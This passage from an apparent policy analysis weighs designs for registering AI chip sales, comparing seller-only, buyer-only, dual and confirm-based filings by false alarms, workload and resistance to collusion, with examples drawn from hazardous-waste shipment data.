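The authority could reduce the problem by hiding part of the record. It might tell the cloud company that a delivery was on its way, ask how many servers arrived, and request the chip numbers from ten servers of the authority's choosing. If ten of the 100 servers on the distributor's list were missing, the authority would have about a two-thirds chance of asking for at least one of them. An honest clerk would then discover that the server wasn't there, but a dishonest one could copy the numbers from the packing list, as with a full filing.

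The rule must also say what happens when the buyer doesn't respond. If silence counted as consent after two weeks, a shell company that never answered would look the same as a busy but honest customer. The waste rules treat silence as a warning, which creates more work but keeps the check useful.

### Asking for a second filing only sometimes

The authority could still require the seller and buyer to file separately for the sales where separate filings are most likely to reveal something, and accept one confirmed filing for the rest. Cross-border sales, large batches and sales to first-time buyers are obvious candidates for separate filings.

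Suppose 2,500 of the 10,000 transfers meet these criteria, including 40 of the 50 concealed ones. Buyers would file 2,500 reports instead of 10,000. With a 2 percent error rate, false alarms would fall from about 394 to 97, and the share of alerts that are real would rise from 11 to 29 percent. But officials would probably miss the other ten concealed transfers, because they would have no second filing to expose them. As with a quantity threshold, the alerts become more reliable only if concealment is more common in the chosen group than elsewhere.

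Data on hazardous waste shipments give a rough idea of how many chip sales a rule for new trading partners might cover. The Office of Evaluation Sciences found that 48 percent of sender-receiver pairs had only one shipment between them. The others averaged about 0.9 shipments a month over 15.4 months, or roughly 14 each. Multiplying these averages is crude, but it suggests that about one shipment in eight was a pair's first. If the chip trade were similar, asking buyers to file only on their first purchase from each seller would cut their filings by almost 90 percent. A smuggler could get around the rule by placing a small lawful order first, so it should also cover any unusually large order that follows.

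In the example chain, the criteria would cover the distributor's sale, which crosses a border; the cloud company's sale to the dealer, which involves 800 chips; and the dealer's sales to customers who have never bought an AI chip before. The designer's regular sales to the server maker are the best candidates for a single filing, although those may cross a border too. To save much work, the authority would probably have to exempt some cross-border sales between established partners.

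The buyer must be able to tell from its own records whether it has to file. The cloud company knows that its servers came from Singapore and how many it bought. If it filed only when the registry asked, a seller could prevent the request by filing nothing. Random requests could still be a useful addition, because a seller inventing a customer wouldn't know which sales the registry would ask about.

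For cross-border sales, BIS could make the buyer's filing a condition of the exemption in its November 2026 rule. That would give BIS some leverage over a Malaysian buyer that wanted more chips.

### The four main designs compared

The table uses the same 10,000 transfers, with 20 concealed by the seller alone and 30 by the buyer alone. It assumes that honest companies never forget to file or confirm, and that 30 percent of confirming buyers check the record.

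| Design | Missing reports found | False alarms | Work added | Resistance to collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller only | None promptly, though later resales reveal some | None from matching | 10,000 filings | Low: a seller can hide or invent a sale alone |
| Buyer only | None promptly, though later resales reveal some | None from matching | 10,000 filings, spread over more companies | Low: a buyer can hide a purchase alone |
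| Both | All 50 | About 394 | 20,000 filings and 444 alerts | Moderate: a false report needs a second company to repeat it |
| Seller files, buyer confirms | 30, or all 50 if buyers must report undeclared deliveries | About 60 | 10,000 filings, 10,000 confirmations and 90 to 110 alerts | Lower than with two filings: a careless buyer may approve a false report |
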